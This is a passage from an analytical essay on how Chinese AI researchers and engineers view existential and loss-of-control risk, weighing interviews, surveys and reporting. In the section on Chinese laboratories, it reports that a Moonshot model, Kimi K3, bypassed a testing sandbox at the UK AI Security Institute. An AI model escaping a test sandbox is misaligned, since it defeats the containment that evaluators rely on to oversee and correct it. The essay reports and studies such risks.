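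Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. His laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. Neither Zhou nor Zhang gives a probability of disaster in the statements that Logogram collects.

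These views resemble Western ones in outline, but Logogram finds the details vague. In their 2021 article, for instance, Liu and colleagues describe "consciousness" in one place as something to build into AGI and in another as a reason people might lose control of it. A scientist who uses the word so loosely could answer a question about strong AI in several ways.

Logogram argues that the statements should be taken as sincere because most of them appeared in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, and were not promoted abroad. Prominent people in China rarely contradict Party guidelines in public, but they have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not settled its position. The three scientists are still a poor guide to their colleagues' views, because Logogram chose them for being among the most outspoken on safety. MIRI's collection includes a 2024 interview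 in which Zeng warned that AGI or superintelligence may be far more intelligent than people. The collection has the same slant, because its purpose is to find promising signals.

### What engineers told reporters in 2026

Engineers at China's top AI laboratories gave quite a different view when The Wall Street Journal interviewed them in September 2026 (republished in Mint, 2026). Some said the technology was still so immature that an existential threat looked distant. They thought their own models trailed American ones by months or more.

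Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the Journal that progress is faster in the United States, so people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things". She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society.

Her first point has some support from outside China. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Participants at frontier companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Working close to the best models may have persuaded them, although people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join such companies. The study counts only five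 companies, all American-owned, as frontier developers, and it lists participants by role without their countries, so it cannot serve as a comparison with China.

However, a lag of months does not make the threat distant. If an American engineer expects dangerous AI in five years and Chinese laboratories are a year behind, a Chinese engineer who shares that forecast should expect Chinese laboratories to build it in six. Human extinction would also include people in China, whichever country's system caused it. Being behind the frontier can explain why Chinese engineers have seen fewer alarming results at work, but it gives them little reason to rate the danger to humanity lower.

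Chinese laboratories now have alarming results of their own. CNA reports that researchers said Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026. In July Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees that the company would work for two years on AI that can improve itself and spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. He evidently doesn't think self-improving AI is far off.

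Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post of 13 September that within six months to a year AI would probably write kernels, the low-level code he specializes in, as well as he does. In the parts translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he was most afraid that a few companies, Anthropic first among them, would control the best systems. He felt unable to slow down because other companies would build the same models anyway. He also broke off a remark about communism in case the censors blocked the post.

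These statements followed a 12 September essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and continued limits on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry called the American warnings "fearmongering". ChinaTalk found that commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu and that some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism. An engineer who played down extinction that week may have been rejecting an American argument for holding China back, regardless of their view of the risk itself.

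Day-to-day indifference to extinction isn't unique to China. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* discusses a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named an existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. A larger group worried about controlling future systems or aligning them with human goals.

### Qian, Tse and the weight of interviews

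Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI (formerly Concordia Consulting), gave Reuters a different account from Qian's, saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritize them. The two accounts could both be true if Tse meant senior scientists and safety specialists and Qian meant staff at commercial laboratories. They still disagree about how much the difference matters, since a laboratory that shares a worry but gives it low priority may do little about it. Tse has reason to stress agreement, because Concordia AI works to build understanding between the two countries on AI safety. Neither he nor Qian gave figures.

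American visitors came away with an impression closer to Tse's. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe six days of talks about losing control of AI, held in Shanghai and Beijing in April. They concluded that the two sides had a basis for structured dialogue. However, they had gone to China to argue for such dialogue, and they quote none of the researchers they met.

Interviews are the only evidence on what researchers in China think now. No survey of them from 2025 or 2026 has surfaced, and the AI Impacts answers from December 2024 predate the models these engineers were comparing with their own. Interviews can also reveal people's reasons, such as Liu's fear of monopoly, which a survey answer giving only a probability or a yes would not show.

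These interviews cannot show how common a view is. The Journal does not state how many engineers it interviewed or how it found them. Even if two thirds of engineers believed in an existential risk, as two thirds of Zeng and Sun's respondents did in 2021, a reporter who spoke to ten would expect to meet about three who did not, enough to write that "some" engineers were unconcerned. An engineer who calls the threat distant could also have answered yes to the 2021 question, which did not ask when the danger would arrive.

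Some of the people interviewed are named, so they also risk more than anonymous respondents do. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reports that reprisals have made critics of state surveillance in China rarer. Fear of reprisals probably affects what scientists say about surveillance more than what they say about AI escaping human control, a risk that the government's own safety framework now describes in some detail.
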